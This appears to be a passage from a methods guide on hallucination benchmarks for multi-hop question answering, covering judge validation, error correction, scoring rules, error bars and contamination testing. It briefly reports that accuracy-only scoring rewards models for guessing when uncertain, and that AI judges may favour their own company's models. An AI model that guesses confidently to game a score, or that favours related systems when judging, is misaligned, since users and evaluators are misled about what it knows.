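The correctness prompt was also longer and more structured than the faithfulness prompt, which could have explained the improvement. To check, the researchers wrote a short version of the correctness prompt and a structured version of the faithfulness prompt, and ran GPT-5-mini on all 900 answers with each of the four. These are its kappas with the annotator:

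| Criterion | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Switching the criterion from faithfulness to correctness raised kappa by 0.31 with short prompts and 0.43 with structured ones. Adding structure made little difference to the correctness prompt and made the faithfulness prompt worse. The extra rules in the longest prompt didn't help consistently. Added details in the answers caused many of the false alarms under the faithfulness prompt, and removing them cut the false-alarm rate from 52.9% to 23.2%.

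Older automatic methods did worse than the good judges. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer shares with the reference in the same order, and BERTScore compares their meanings numerically. Both had kappas between 0.32 and 0.49, and ROUGE-L missed nearly half of the hallucinated answers. Counting shared words is a weak test because a wrong answer can share many words with the correct one, as in the Corran Bridge example, where "Jon Pell founded Halden Works" has three of its five words in common with the true sentence. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, flagged about 96% of all answers at its standard setting, and its kappa was at most 0.05.

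But these are errors only by the standard of factual correctness. The entailment model was applying a faithfulness criterion to a reference of a few words. Multi-hop items with passages need that criterion too, and reusing the correctness prompt for it would lead the judge to accept true details that the passages don't contain. The study has no human faithfulness labels, so it doesn't show how well these judges would assess faithfulness to passages.

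The results on length matter more for multi-hop work because written reasoning is usually longer than 96 tokens. The three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. A judge will probably do better if it labels one hop at a time and cites a passage for each label, though the study did not test this.

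Valjakka and colleagues conclude that every automatic method agreed with the annotator substantially less than a second person did, but this slightly understates how well the best judges did. On answers that had not hit the length limit, Claude Opus 4.7 had a kappa of 0.81 under the correctness prompt, compared with 0.83 for the second person. On answers cut off at the limit, the figures were 0.58 and 0.75.

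The study covers only English questions with short references and answers from three small models. It treated one person's labels as the truth, without adjudication, so some of the errors attributed to the judges may be the annotator's. Providers also update their models, so a judge may behave differently after it is validated.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

Kappa shows how closely a judge matches people, but not how far its errors shift the hallucination rate. Two other figures are needed for that. Sensitivity is the share of truly hallucinated units that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of sound units that it passes. If the true rate is $r$, the judge flags $r \times \text{sensitivity}$ correctly and $(1-r)(1-\text{specificity})$ by mistake. Adding these gives the observed rate, and solving for $r$ gives

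$$r=\frac{\text{observed rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Under the correctness prompt, GPT-5.4 caught 121 of Llama-3-8B's 134 hallucinated answers, a sensitivity of 90.3%, and passed 146 of the 166 sound ones, a specificity of 88.0%. The observed hallucination rate was 47.0%, so the corrected rate is (0.470 + 0.880 − 1) / (0.903 + 0.880 − 1), or 44.7%. This necessarily matches the annotator's rate, because the sensitivity and specificity come from the same 300 answers.

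A judge is best tested on a model it was not validated on. The last column below applies the values from Llama-3-8B to all three models.

| Answers from | Annotator | GPT-5.4, uncorrected | GPT-5.4, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 47.0% | 44.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38.0% | 37.7% | 32.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.0% | 58.7% | 59.6% |

The correction made both of the other estimates worse. It assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on every model, but GPT-5.4's specificity was 91% on Gemma's answers and only 73% on Mistral's. Mistral tended to write longer answers, which may explain the difference. The correction did not change the order of the three models, but it widened the gap between Gemma and Mistral from 13 points to 27.

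Even when those rates do carry over, the formula is fragile if hallucinations are rare. If 10% of hops were hallucinated, a judge with GPT-5.4's sensitivity and specificity would flag about 20% of hops, and more than half of those flags would be false alarms. The formula would correct the rate to 10% if the specificity were exact. But a specificity estimated from 166 sound answers could easily be off by five percentage points in either direction, which would put the corrected rate anywhere from about 4% to 15%. A validation sample therefore needs plenty of sound hops as well as hallucinated ones.

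A negative corrected rate means the judge flagged fewer units than its assumed false-alarm rate alone would produce, so the assumed specificity is too low for that model. If sensitivity and specificity sum to barely more than 1, the judge is almost useless and the formula cannot correct for that. For example, under the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of Mistral's 300 answers. The formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is then 0.02, so a one-point error in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by about 49 points.

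A safer method is to have people check a fresh sample of each new model's responses, including some that the judge flagged and some that it passed. The annotator confirmed 77% of GPT-5.4's flags on Mistral's answers and found hallucinations in 14% of the answers it passed. Weighting these rates by the shares of answers flagged and passed gives 0.587 × 0.77 + 0.413 × 0.14, or 51%, the expected result. This method works even if the judge's error rates differ between models, but it saves only a modest amount of labour. With a judge this accurate, checking 100 responses from each group would give a margin of error of about 5.6 points, compared with about 6.9 for labelling 200 random responses without a judge.

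### Whether a judge can replace an annotator

Some developers want to use a judge as one of the annotators instead of checking it against a fixed set of correct labels. He, Leng and colleagues (2025) propose a test for this in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*. They calculate Krippendorff's alpha for a group of people, then recalculate it with the model replacing each person in turn. If alpha hardly changes, the model is about as consistent with the group as the people are with each other.

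The test needs a definition of "hardly". An ordinary significance test is unsuitable, because a small sample often fails to reveal a real difference. He and colleagues use an equivalence test, in which the researchers set a margin and the data must rule out both a larger drop and a larger rise. The model passed on MovieLens 100K, a set of film ratings (p = 0.004), but not on the political claims in PolitiFact (p = 0.155). The PolitiFact data could not rule out a difference larger than the margin, but that doesn't show that the model differed from people.

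For the Corran Bridge benchmark, three people would label the same steps. The developers would calculate alpha once for the three people, then three more times with the judge replacing a different person each time. Passing this test would be useful evidence but not enough. If people barely agree with each other, almost any annotator can pass. A judge that shares the group's mistakes will also pass, and one that flags slightly too many steps might. The developers would still have to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on adjudicated labels.

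Unlike a person, a judge doesn't remember its earlier labels, so running it repeatedly on the same response can measure its consistency. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges three times each on a set of summaries, with identical prompts. Alpha between a judge's own runs was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. Taking the majority label of the three runs raised accuracy by one to three points. Turning off the randomness in the judge's output made accuracy slightly lower than in an average single run, so a repeatable label is not necessarily more accurate. Newer judges may be more consistent, and three runs on a few hundred steps would be enough to check.

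A judge may also favour models from its own company. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes using panels of three judges from different companies to reduce this bias. On some tests the judges vote. On others, one judge drawn from the panel decides each case, which spreads the bias across companies without removing it.

Checking an automatic judge with a second model gives weaker evidence than checking it against people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark of tasks that people find easy, used a Gemini model to mark responses from 18 models. A Claude model then reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged only 3% as possibly defensible. This suggests that few of them were marked wrong unfairly. But the review did not cover answers marked right, so it provides no estimate of how many errors the first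 judge missed, which is the number a hallucination benchmark most needs.

### Four hallucination scores

Once the labels are trustworthy, developers have to decide what to count. Suppose two invented models each answer 100 three-hop questions:

| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, no hallucinated hop | 60 | 58 |
| Right answer, hallucinated hop | 12 | 4 |
| Wrong answer, hallucinated hop | 20 | 8 |
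| Wrong answer, no hallucinated hop | 4 | 4 |
| Abstention | 4 | 26 |

Model A's responses contain 40 hallucinated hops in total and Model B's contain 14. Every answered chain has three hops, and the abstentions contain none. (In practice, a model could name the wrong company and only then write that it can't find the founder.)

| Score | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Right answers / all responses | 72% | 62% |
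| Hop rate | Hallucinated hops / hops written | 40/288 = 13.9% | 14/222 = 6.3% |
| Chain rate | Responses with any hallucinated hop / all responses | 32% | 12% |
| Unsound right answers | Right answers with a hallucinated hop / right answers | 12/72 = 16.7% | 4/62 = 6.5% |
| Wrong instead of abstaining | Wrong answers / responses that are not correct | 24/28 = 85.7% | 12/38 = 31.6% |

The chain rate is the best main result because it is the chance that a response contains an invented link. The hop rate is easier to compare across question lengths, but developers have to state its denominator. Dividing by all 300 hops in the gold chains instead of the hops each model wrote would lower the hop rate to 13.3% for Model A and 4.7% for Model B, since abstentions would count as hops without errors.

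The share of right answers with a hallucinated hop is the score that most justifies building a multi-hop benchmark. For Model A, that share is one in six. Its Corran Bridge response, for example, wrongly names Jon Pell but still gives the right answer, 1871.

The last score in the table needs only the final answers, so it is common in benchmarks without step labels. It is often called the hallucination rate, but it leaves out the lucky answers and includes wrong answers that came from misreading the question. It is also unstable for very accurate models. For example, a model that gets 99 of 100 questions right and one wrong has a rate of 100%.

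### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Suppose a model has narrowed the founder down to two equally likely candidates, Mira Oste and Edda Renn. Under accuracy scoring, guessing earns half a point on average and abstaining earns nothing. Guessing would still have the higher expected score if the chance of being right were only 1%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this kind of scoring encourages models to guess when they are uncertain.

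A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $\lambda$ points and an abstention earns 0, then a model that has a probability $p$ of being right can expect $p-\lambda(1-p)$ from answering. This is positive only when

$$p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

A penalty of 1 therefore makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 3 above 75%. Applied to the two invented models, the penalty reverses their order:

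| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 72 | 62 |
| 1 | 50% | 48 | 50 |
| 3 | 75% | 0 | 26 |
| 9 | 90% | −144 | −46 |

With a penalty of 9, a model that abstained on every question would score 0 and beat them both. The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer does, so developers should choose it before they see results and state it in the prompt, where the model can take it into account. They should also publish how many answerable questions the model abstained on, since a model that abstains too readily isn't much use.

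The longer the chain, the more likely a model's confidence is to fall below the threshold for answering. A model that is 80% sure of each of three hops, independently, is only 51% sure of the whole chain. It should answer, by a narrow margin, if the penalty is 1, and abstain if the penalty is 3. It could still write out the hops it can support and stop at the one it cannot.

Penalising only wrong answers leaves right answers with a hallucinated hop unpenalised. The simplest remedy is to give a point only for a right answer with a sound chain and subtract a point for each response with a hallucinated hop. Model A would then score 60 − 32 = 28 and Model B 58 − 12 = 46. Artificial Analysis applies a similar rule on its legal benchmark, where even work that meets every criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination. Items with a deliberately missing hop need another rule, because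 abstention is the correct response and should earn the full point.

### What AA-Omniscience shows

A large test of factual recall shows the effect of these choices. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced 6,000 questions on 42 topics to measure both factual recall and how well a model identifies gaps in its knowledge. The current version has 3,000 questions, after the removal of those that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page reports accuracy, a net score that penalises wrong answers but not refusals, and a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

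Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads on accuracy (79%) and on the net score (67), but its hallucination rate is not among the lowest. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its definition implies, about 12% of the model's answers are wrong, which is 57% of the 21% of questions it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon, also at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model judging by its name, at 8%. A model that answers few questions correctly can still get a low rate on this measure by often declining to answer.

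So the most suitable model depends on what a user needs. Claude Fable 5.2 would be wrong on about 13% of the questions it answered, ignoring partial answers. A model with 40% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate would be wrong on under 6% of the questions it answered, but it would leave well over half of all questions unanswered. Its net score would be about 38, far below Claude Fable 5.2's.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the hallucination rate on the earlier version of the test fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. This is good evidence that developers can make a model abstain more without making it less useful. However, the test requires single answers from memory and doesn't score the reasoning, so it can't show whether a model would invent a founder when given the passages.

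### Error bars

A score from a limited set of questions would change somewhat with a different set. For a rate $r$ from $N$ independent responses, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{N}}$$

With a chain rate of 30% and 500 responses, the margin of error is ±4 points. The formula wrongly gives a margin of zero when no response is hallucinated. The Wilson interval handles that case, giving a range of 0% to 3.7% for 0 hallucinations in 100 responses.

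As with agreement, the margin comes out too small when related responses are treated as independent. *Humanity's First Exam* has 544 prompts in 136 families, each with one original prompt and three close variants, and every model answered each prompt six times. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8% of its 3,264 responses right. The formula above gives a margin of ±0.5 points, but Kelly and colleagues resampled whole families and got ±1.5 points. A multi-hop benchmark should likewise resample questions together when they share a chain or a set of passages.

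When two models answer the same questions, checking whether their error bars overlap wastes information. Suppose that, of 500 questions, both models hallucinate in their chains for 70, only the first does for another 30, and only the second does for another 15. Their hallucination rates are 20% and 17%, with margins of over three points each, so the error bars overlap. The 70 shared failures don't help show which model is better, so McNemar's test, which Valjakka and colleagues used to compare prompts, counts only the 45 questions where the outcomes differed. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 30 to 15 would occur only about 4% of the time, which is some evidence of a real difference.

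None of these margins accounts for the judge's mistakes. To account for them, developers can resample the human-labelled examples along with the questions and repeat the correction on each resample.

### Repeated runs

A model may hallucinate on a question in one run and not in the next. Running each question several times measures this inconsistency, but adding new questions is a more efficient way to narrow the error bars. Suppose the chain rate is 30%, and half of the variance comes from differences between questions and half from differences between runs. Asking 500 questions once would give a margin of ±4.0 points. Asking each of them six times would reduce it to ±3.1, whereas asking 3,000 questions once would reduce it to ±1.6 for the same number of responses.

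*Humanity's First Exam* does this by counting how often four runs of the same prompt would all be correct. If $c$ of the six runs are correct, the probability that four runs drawn from them all are is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

One failure in six leaves ordinary accuracy at 83% but reduces this score to 5/15, or 33%. The strictest score multiplies the results for the four prompts in a family, so a model must get all 16 runs right. (Kelly and colleagues call this reliability; it is consistency in the sense used for models here.)

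Three of the 18 models show how far the scores diverge:

| Model | Accuracy on a single run | All 16 runs in a family correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The gap between the first and last models grew from 6.6 points to 29.4. Some of this growth is arithmetic, since even a small error rate compounds over 16 attempts. On average across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and the rest from prompts it sometimes got right. Refusals also count as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's strict score by 4.4 points. The researchers chose prompts that had caused at least one earlier model to fail, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail on everyday tasks.

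The same calculation can be applied to hallucinated hops. If a model names Oste as the founder in 14 of 20 runs and Pell in the other six, it is right 70% of the time. The chance that four runs drawn from the 20 all name Oste is only 21%, so someone who asked four times would probably see Pell at least once. Repeated runs can also separate consistent errors from guesses. A model that names Pell in every run is making a consistent error, perhaps caused by something in the passages, while one that names a different founder each time is probably guessing. Because the entities are invented, a developer can also easily add variants by renaming the bridge, the company and the founder without changing the chain.

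## Testing for contamination before release

A model that names Mira Oste in all twenty runs has probably read the second passage, but it could name her without reading anything if its training data included the Corran Bridge item. Developers should check for such contamination before release, while they can still rewrite or drop an item without invalidating anyone's results. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 medical benchmarks and found that 49 did not address contamination.

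### Four kinds of exposure

The Corran Bridge is fictional, so a question about real facts shows the problem better. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when Los Angeles hosted the Games, so the answer is the United States. A model may have seen this material in four ways.

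| Seen in training | Example | Claim that becomes doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Whole item | The question with its answer | That the model worked anything out |
| Source passages | The articles from which the item was written | That the model relied on the supplied text |
| Single facts | Her birth year on one page, the 1984 host on another | That the model relied on the supplied text |
| Direct association | Many pages that mention both Johansson and the United States | That a right answer required the birth year |

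Contamination is most harmful when a model has seen the whole item, because it can recite the gold chain along with the answer. Even the labels annotators give its steps are then weak evidence about how it reasons. If the model has learned only a direct association, its answer is still weak evidence of reasoning, but the step labels remain informative because annotators can check whatever steps it writes.

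Exposure to passages or single facts matters only if the benchmark is meant to test reading. Items without passages depend on the model already knowing the facts. Even when an item includes passages, a model that remembers every fact still has to link them, and it may fail to. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) studied models that answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly. Without writing out steps, these models still failed to combine facts about people who had never appeared in a combined context during training.

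Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, treat prior access as contamination only when it gives a model a route to the score other than the ability being tested. They sort contamination into five types, according to which precautions fail to stop it:

- direct, where the item itself reached the training data, even as a paraphrase or translation
- derivative, where the material behind the item did
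- temporal, where training continued until after the event that settled the answer
- distributional, where the item is new but its pattern is very familiar
- acquired, where the model finds the answer during the test, for example by searching the web

In the taxonomy, whole-item exposure is direct contamination, and the other rows of the table are mostly derivative contamination. Keeping the items private prevents only the direct type. The taxonomy also covers two risks that the table leaves out. A model may have trained on thousands of questions built like MuSiQue's, and a model with a search tool may look up the answer.

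The types work better as a checklist than as labels. When two outside coders applied them to published evaluations, the kappas for the five types ranged from 0.00 to 0.33. Agreement was low partly because few of the documents mentioned some of the types.

### Two directions of bias

Contamination can make a hallucination rate too low or too high.

Suppose a model remembers that the answer is the United States and writes that Johansson was born in 1996. The chain looks consistent because Atlanta hosted the Games that year, and the response will pass an answer check. Labeling each step catches the wrong year. But a model that remembers the whole chain will also write the right year, and its response won't show that it would have invented one on unfamiliar material, so the measured hallucination rate will be too low.

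The opposite can happen when developers alter a real passage. If they change the birth year to 1988, when Seoul hosted the Games, the correct answer becomes South Korea. A model that writes "1984" from memory contradicts the passage, so annotators must label the step as hallucinated, even though the model invented nothing. It's still a failure to follow the text, but developers should report it separately. *Hi-Q* (2026), which describes a system for multi-hop search, reports that GPT-5 often supplied linking entities that the system had never retrieved, which is some evidence that models fill in links from memory. That experiment did not use altered passages, so it doesn't show how often memory overrides them. Developers can avoid the conflict between memory and passage by replacing the person as well as the fact.

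Either bias may affect some models more than others. Angulo and colleagues cite a machine translation study in which contamination inflated the scores of an 8-billion-parameter model about 2.5 times as much as those of a 1-billion-parameter model. Contamination can therefore change models' rankings as well as their scores.

### Provenance and dates

The easiest test requires only records of the date each item was written, the origin and publication date of its source texts, and each model's stated training cutoff. It produces a list of what each model could have seen. An item written in June 2026 can't be in training data that ended in March 2026, though its source article from 2019 probably is.

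The cutoff is the weak point because it is the provider's own statement, and Angulo and colleagues note that later training and web retrieval both blur it. Benchmark developers can also leak their own drafts. Angulo and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through web interfaces. The records should therefore list every service that received draft items and whether its terms allow training on them.

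### Searching open training data

Some training corpora are public, so developers can search them for benchmark items. The usual method compares n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive words. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests treating an item as suspicious if matching 8-grams cover more than 80% of it.

The Corran Bridge question has 15 words and therefore eight 8-grams, starting at words 1 to 8. Suppose a corpus contains a quiz question with the same wording except that "Forth" replaces "Corran", the thirteenth word. The three 8-grams that include this word don't match, but the other five do. Together they cover the first 12 words, or 80% of the question, which is right at the threshold, although the quiz question is about a different bridge with a different builder.

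The corpus might contain "When was the person who founded the Corran Bridge's builder born? 1871." This text reveals both the item's question and its answer, but none of its 8-grams match the item.

A person therefore has to read the matches, and developers should also search for texts with similar meaning, because missed paraphrases are a serious gap. Angulo and colleagues cite a study in which training a 13-billion-parameter model on rephrased test items raised its scores to the level of GPT-4. *DVD* (2026) reports that training only on rewritten variants inflated scores considerably and that widely used detection methods failed.

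Multi-hop items need another search, for documents that contain both the first entity and the answer. Yang and colleagues searched about 4.8 billion public documents this way. They started with roughly 100,000 questions and kept the 7,232 whose first entity and answer never appeared in the same document. They also checked an older dataset, Compositional Celebrities, against a single public corpus and found at least one document containing both for 7,415 of its 8,693 questions (85%). The share was 100% for questions about the capital of a celebrity's country and 21% for those about the country's name in Urdu.

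The filtering seems to matter. When models had to answer without writing out steps, they combined facts successfully about a third as often on the filtered questions as on an unfiltered set. But the filtered set also had stricter scoring, so exposure may explain only part of the difference.

This search works badly for answers like 1871, because a long document about a bridge may mention that year for unrelated reasons. Requiring both terms in the same paragraph would remove many false matches. For a closed model, a match in a public corpus is a good reason to suspect contamination, since the model's developers may have collected the same page. The lack of a match is much weaker evidence that the question is uncontaminated, because they may have collected pages that the corpus doesn't include.

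### Closed-book runs, whole and hop by hop

Developers should run every question closed-book and then ask each of its single-hop questions separately. The next table gives published results for whole questions, as the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference. The GPT results come from *Hi-Q* and the Qwen results from *Scaling Multi-Hop Training Data via Graph-Constrained Path Selection* (2026). The two papers used different samples of questions.

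| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29.4% | 23.1% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5 | not reported | not reported | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-32B-Base | 12.4% | not reported | 3.1% |

HotpotQA is the most exposed of the three for GPT-4o-mini. *GRASP* (2026) found the same contrast with a Gemini model, which did surprisingly well on HotpotQA without context but much worse on MuSiQue. GPT-5 answered almost twice as many MuSiQue questions as GPT-4o-mini, so screening with a small model would leave in many items that a stronger one can answer from memory.

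Combining the whole question with its hops helps to identify the kind of exposure:

| Whole question | Single hops | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | All right | The model knows the facts and may have linked them from memory |
| Right | At least one wrong | A direct association, a memorised item or a lucky guess |
| Wrong | All right | The model knows the facts but has not linked them |
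| Wrong | At least one wrong | No clear sign of exposure to the item |

The whole question is worth running both with and without written steps. A model that succeeds only with steps has probably linked remembered facts instead of recalling the answer directly.

To detect guesses, Yang and colleagues removed the first entity from the question. They asked which country hosted the Olympics in the year "the person" was born, and excluded the item if the model still answered correctly. A model could be right by guessing the United States, which has hosted often. The same control for the Corran Bridge would ask about "the bridge" without naming it.

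Closed-book runs have two main limits. They can't show whether the model learned a correct answer from a leaked item or from another source, such as an encyclopedia. A wrong answer also doesn't rule out contamination, as the deletion tests on MuSiQue suggested.

### Paired rewrites

A paired test compares each original item with a version that has the same structure but new entities or facts. If memory was helping, the model should do worse on the rewrite. Suppose a model answers 400 pairs as follows:

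| | Rewrite right | Rewrite wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 260 | 60 | 320 |
| Original wrong | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 280 | 120 | 400 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. As in McNemar's test, only the discordant pairs count. Let $b=60$ be the pairs with only the original right, $c=20$ those with only the rewrite right, and $N=400$. The gap and its 95% interval are

$$\frac{b-c}{N}\pm\frac{1.96}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

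This gives 10 points, plus or minus 4.3, or about 6 to 14. The drop is real, but exposure may not be the cause, because the rewritten questions may be harder. Invented names can be awkward for a model to process, a replaced name can leave a pronoun pointing to the wrong person, and replacing a real name may remove useful hints about a person's country or period. When Tao and colleagues changed the names in 73 MuSiQue questions, accuracy fell by only about two points, so the effect of rewriting can be small, but it depends on how well the rewriting is done.

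The best comparison uses items that the model cannot have seen. Developers write 400 new items, rename the entities in those as well, and test the same model on both versions. Because both versions are new to the model, any drop comes from the renaming. If that drop is 4 points, about 6 points of the original 10-point drop remain as possible evidence of exposure. But with similar numbers of discordant pairs, the interval around those 6 points runs from about 0 to 12, so even 800 pairs may not be enough to establish a difference of this size.

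Another option is to run the original test on an older model whose training ended before the source texts existed. This requires no new items, but an older model may also be worse at handling unfamiliar names.

Developers can test for different kinds of contamination by changing different parts of an item. Replacing the names blocks all four kinds of exposure at once, so developers can't tell from a gap in scores which kind caused it. Keeping the names but changing a fact tests whether the model answers from memory instead of the passage. Rewording only the question tests just for memory of the wording and is the weakest of these tests.

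The evidence on rewording comes from *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026), which deliberately exposed models to test material. Singh wrote 2,048 programming tasks with four options each, in which the right option depended on an arbitrary private pairing that could not be worked out by skill. Two versions of each model learned the pairings for opposite halves of the tasks, so for every task one version had been exposed and the other had not. The unexposed versions' accuracy was close to 25%, as expected from guessing.

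| Model and task | Gain, exact task | Gain, reworded | Gain, restructured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 3.2 points | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

Rewording removed almost none of the benefit, so a model that scores equally well on reworded questions may still be contaminated. The gains won't be the same size in ordinary training, because each record appeared 32 times in a short round of extra training, whereas a leaked benchmark might appear only once or twice among trillions of words.

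The best-known use of fresh items is GSM1k, a private set of school mathematics problems that Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2024 to mirror the public test GSM8K. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites accuracy drops of up to 13% on the new problems for model families such as Mistral. As with any rewrite, the new problems could be slightly harder than the originals. The variation between models is better evidence of contamination than the largest drop, because harder problems alone should affect models of similar ability about equally.

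### Tests on the model itself

Other methods look for traces of the text in a model's behaviour. With a completion prompt, a developer gives the model the first half of an item and checks whether it reproduces the rest. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common design with two parts, a "hook" that guides the model towards the text and an alteration that the model could detect only if it had memorised the original. For the Corran Bridge item, a developer could name the benchmark, give the question as far as "the company that built", and see whether the model adds the bridge's name. This test requires only a chat window. It fails when a model refuses to repeat text verbatim, and it gives false alarms when the ending is easy to guess.

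Likelihood scores use the probability that a model assigns to each token, which tends to be higher for text seen in training. The simplest score averages over all tokens, while Min-K% averages over only the least likely ones, where memorization should raise the probability most. However, common phrases also get high probabilities, and many commercial services don't release the probabilities.

Oren and colleagues' 2024 test uses the order of a dataset's items. A model that was never trained on the dataset should not systematically assign a higher probability to the published order than to a random one. A tester calculates the probability of the whole file in its published order and in, for example, 99 random shuffles. Without exposure, the published order has a 1 in 100 chance of being more likely than all 99. The test has an exact false-alarm rate, which is rare among these methods, but it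 requires token probabilities and a fixed order that the developers originally chose at random. It is nearly useless for a new benchmark, which has no published order yet, so its main use before release is to test older datasets, such as MuSiQue, from which developers plan to borrow questions.

A newer approach tests whether showing a model a few examples from a dataset helps it predict the next item. The examples usually help if the model has not seen the dataset, but add little and may interfere if it has memorised it. CoDeC measures this effect with token probabilities. Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, adapted the idea for models that return only text. They ask the model for the next token with and without three similar documents placed before the text, and count how often the added documents correct or spoil the prediction. The prediction changes at only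 about one position in ten, so they choose 16 positions per document where a change is likely.

### How well the detection methods work

Lau and colleagues compared several methods on 11 open models with known training data. The table lists each method's AUC, the probability that a dataset from the training data scores higher than one from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Method | Needs token probabilities | AUC |
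|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood | Yes | 0.585 |
| Min-K% | Yes | 0.599 |
| Likelihood adjusted for how compressible the text is | Yes | 0.759 |
| CoDeC | Yes | 0.961 |
| Completing a passage word for word | No | 0.732 |
| Lau and colleagues' method | No | 0.952 |

The two best results look excellent, but they apply to whole datasets, not single items. The unseen datasets were also newer than the seen ones, so differences in topic or style may have made the two groups easier to separate.

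The new method mostly failed on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded like chatbots 93% of the time instead of continuing the text, which made their scores meaningless. Scores for Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models did not clearly separate older datasets from 2026 material. Lau and colleagues also point out that a stronger model predicts more tokens correctly without help, which leaves fewer changes to count.

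*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three leading methods on 25 models. The methods gave the right result in 201 of 335 cases (60%). They were CoDeC; LLM Dataset Inference, which compares suspect texts with similar texts that the model has not seen; and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, which generates the comparison texts.

The three methods failed in different ways. LLM Dataset Inference got 28 of 32 cases right when it had well-matched comparison texts. But when Zarzecki and colleagues used the test halves of two benchmarks to check the training halves, it wrongly reported that the model OLMo 2 had trained on both training halves, probably because the test and training halves differed in style or difficulty. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference got 12 of 32 right with 2,000 texts per set and 23 with far more data, but few benchmarks are large enough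 to provide that much. CoDeC gave almost the same score to the training and test halves of a dataset, so it could not identify which half a model had seen.

On OLMo 2, the three methods classified 12, 13 and 9 of the 18 cases correctly. All three did worse than always answering "not trained on", which would have been right in 15 cases because the model had trained on the data in only 3.

Contamination tests can also fail on small models. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, deliberately contaminated models of 70 to 410 million parameters and tested a detection method that looks for unusually repetitive outputs. In most conditions the method did no better than chance, although simpler methods could detect the contamination.

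### What a negative result means

A test that detects nothing may mean that the items are clean or that the test is too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give a rough formula for the smallest share of leaked items that a test would usually detect:

$$\alpha_{\min}\approx\frac{2.486}{e\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of items tested, and $e$ is the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items, in standard deviations of the unseen scores. The constant is set for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. With 400 items and a gap of one standard deviation, $\alpha_{\min}$ is 2.486/20, or about 12%, so about 50 items would have to leak before the test had an 80% chance of detecting the leak. The formula is too optimistic for small samples. It underestimated the number of items needed in all nine settings that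 passed the researchers' checks, so it is better for illustration than for planning.

The score gap between a model exposed to test items and one that wasn't depends on what leaked. Shihab and colleagues trained a small model on four copies each of 200 reading-comprehension items, then compared its scores with those of a model trained without them. The gap attributable to exposure was 1.01 for exact text, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for items with their words shuffled. For the answer or its rationale alone, it was −0.01, indistinguishable from no exposure. This is a concern for multi-hop benchmarks because a leaked direct association between an entity and an answer may be just as hard to detect.

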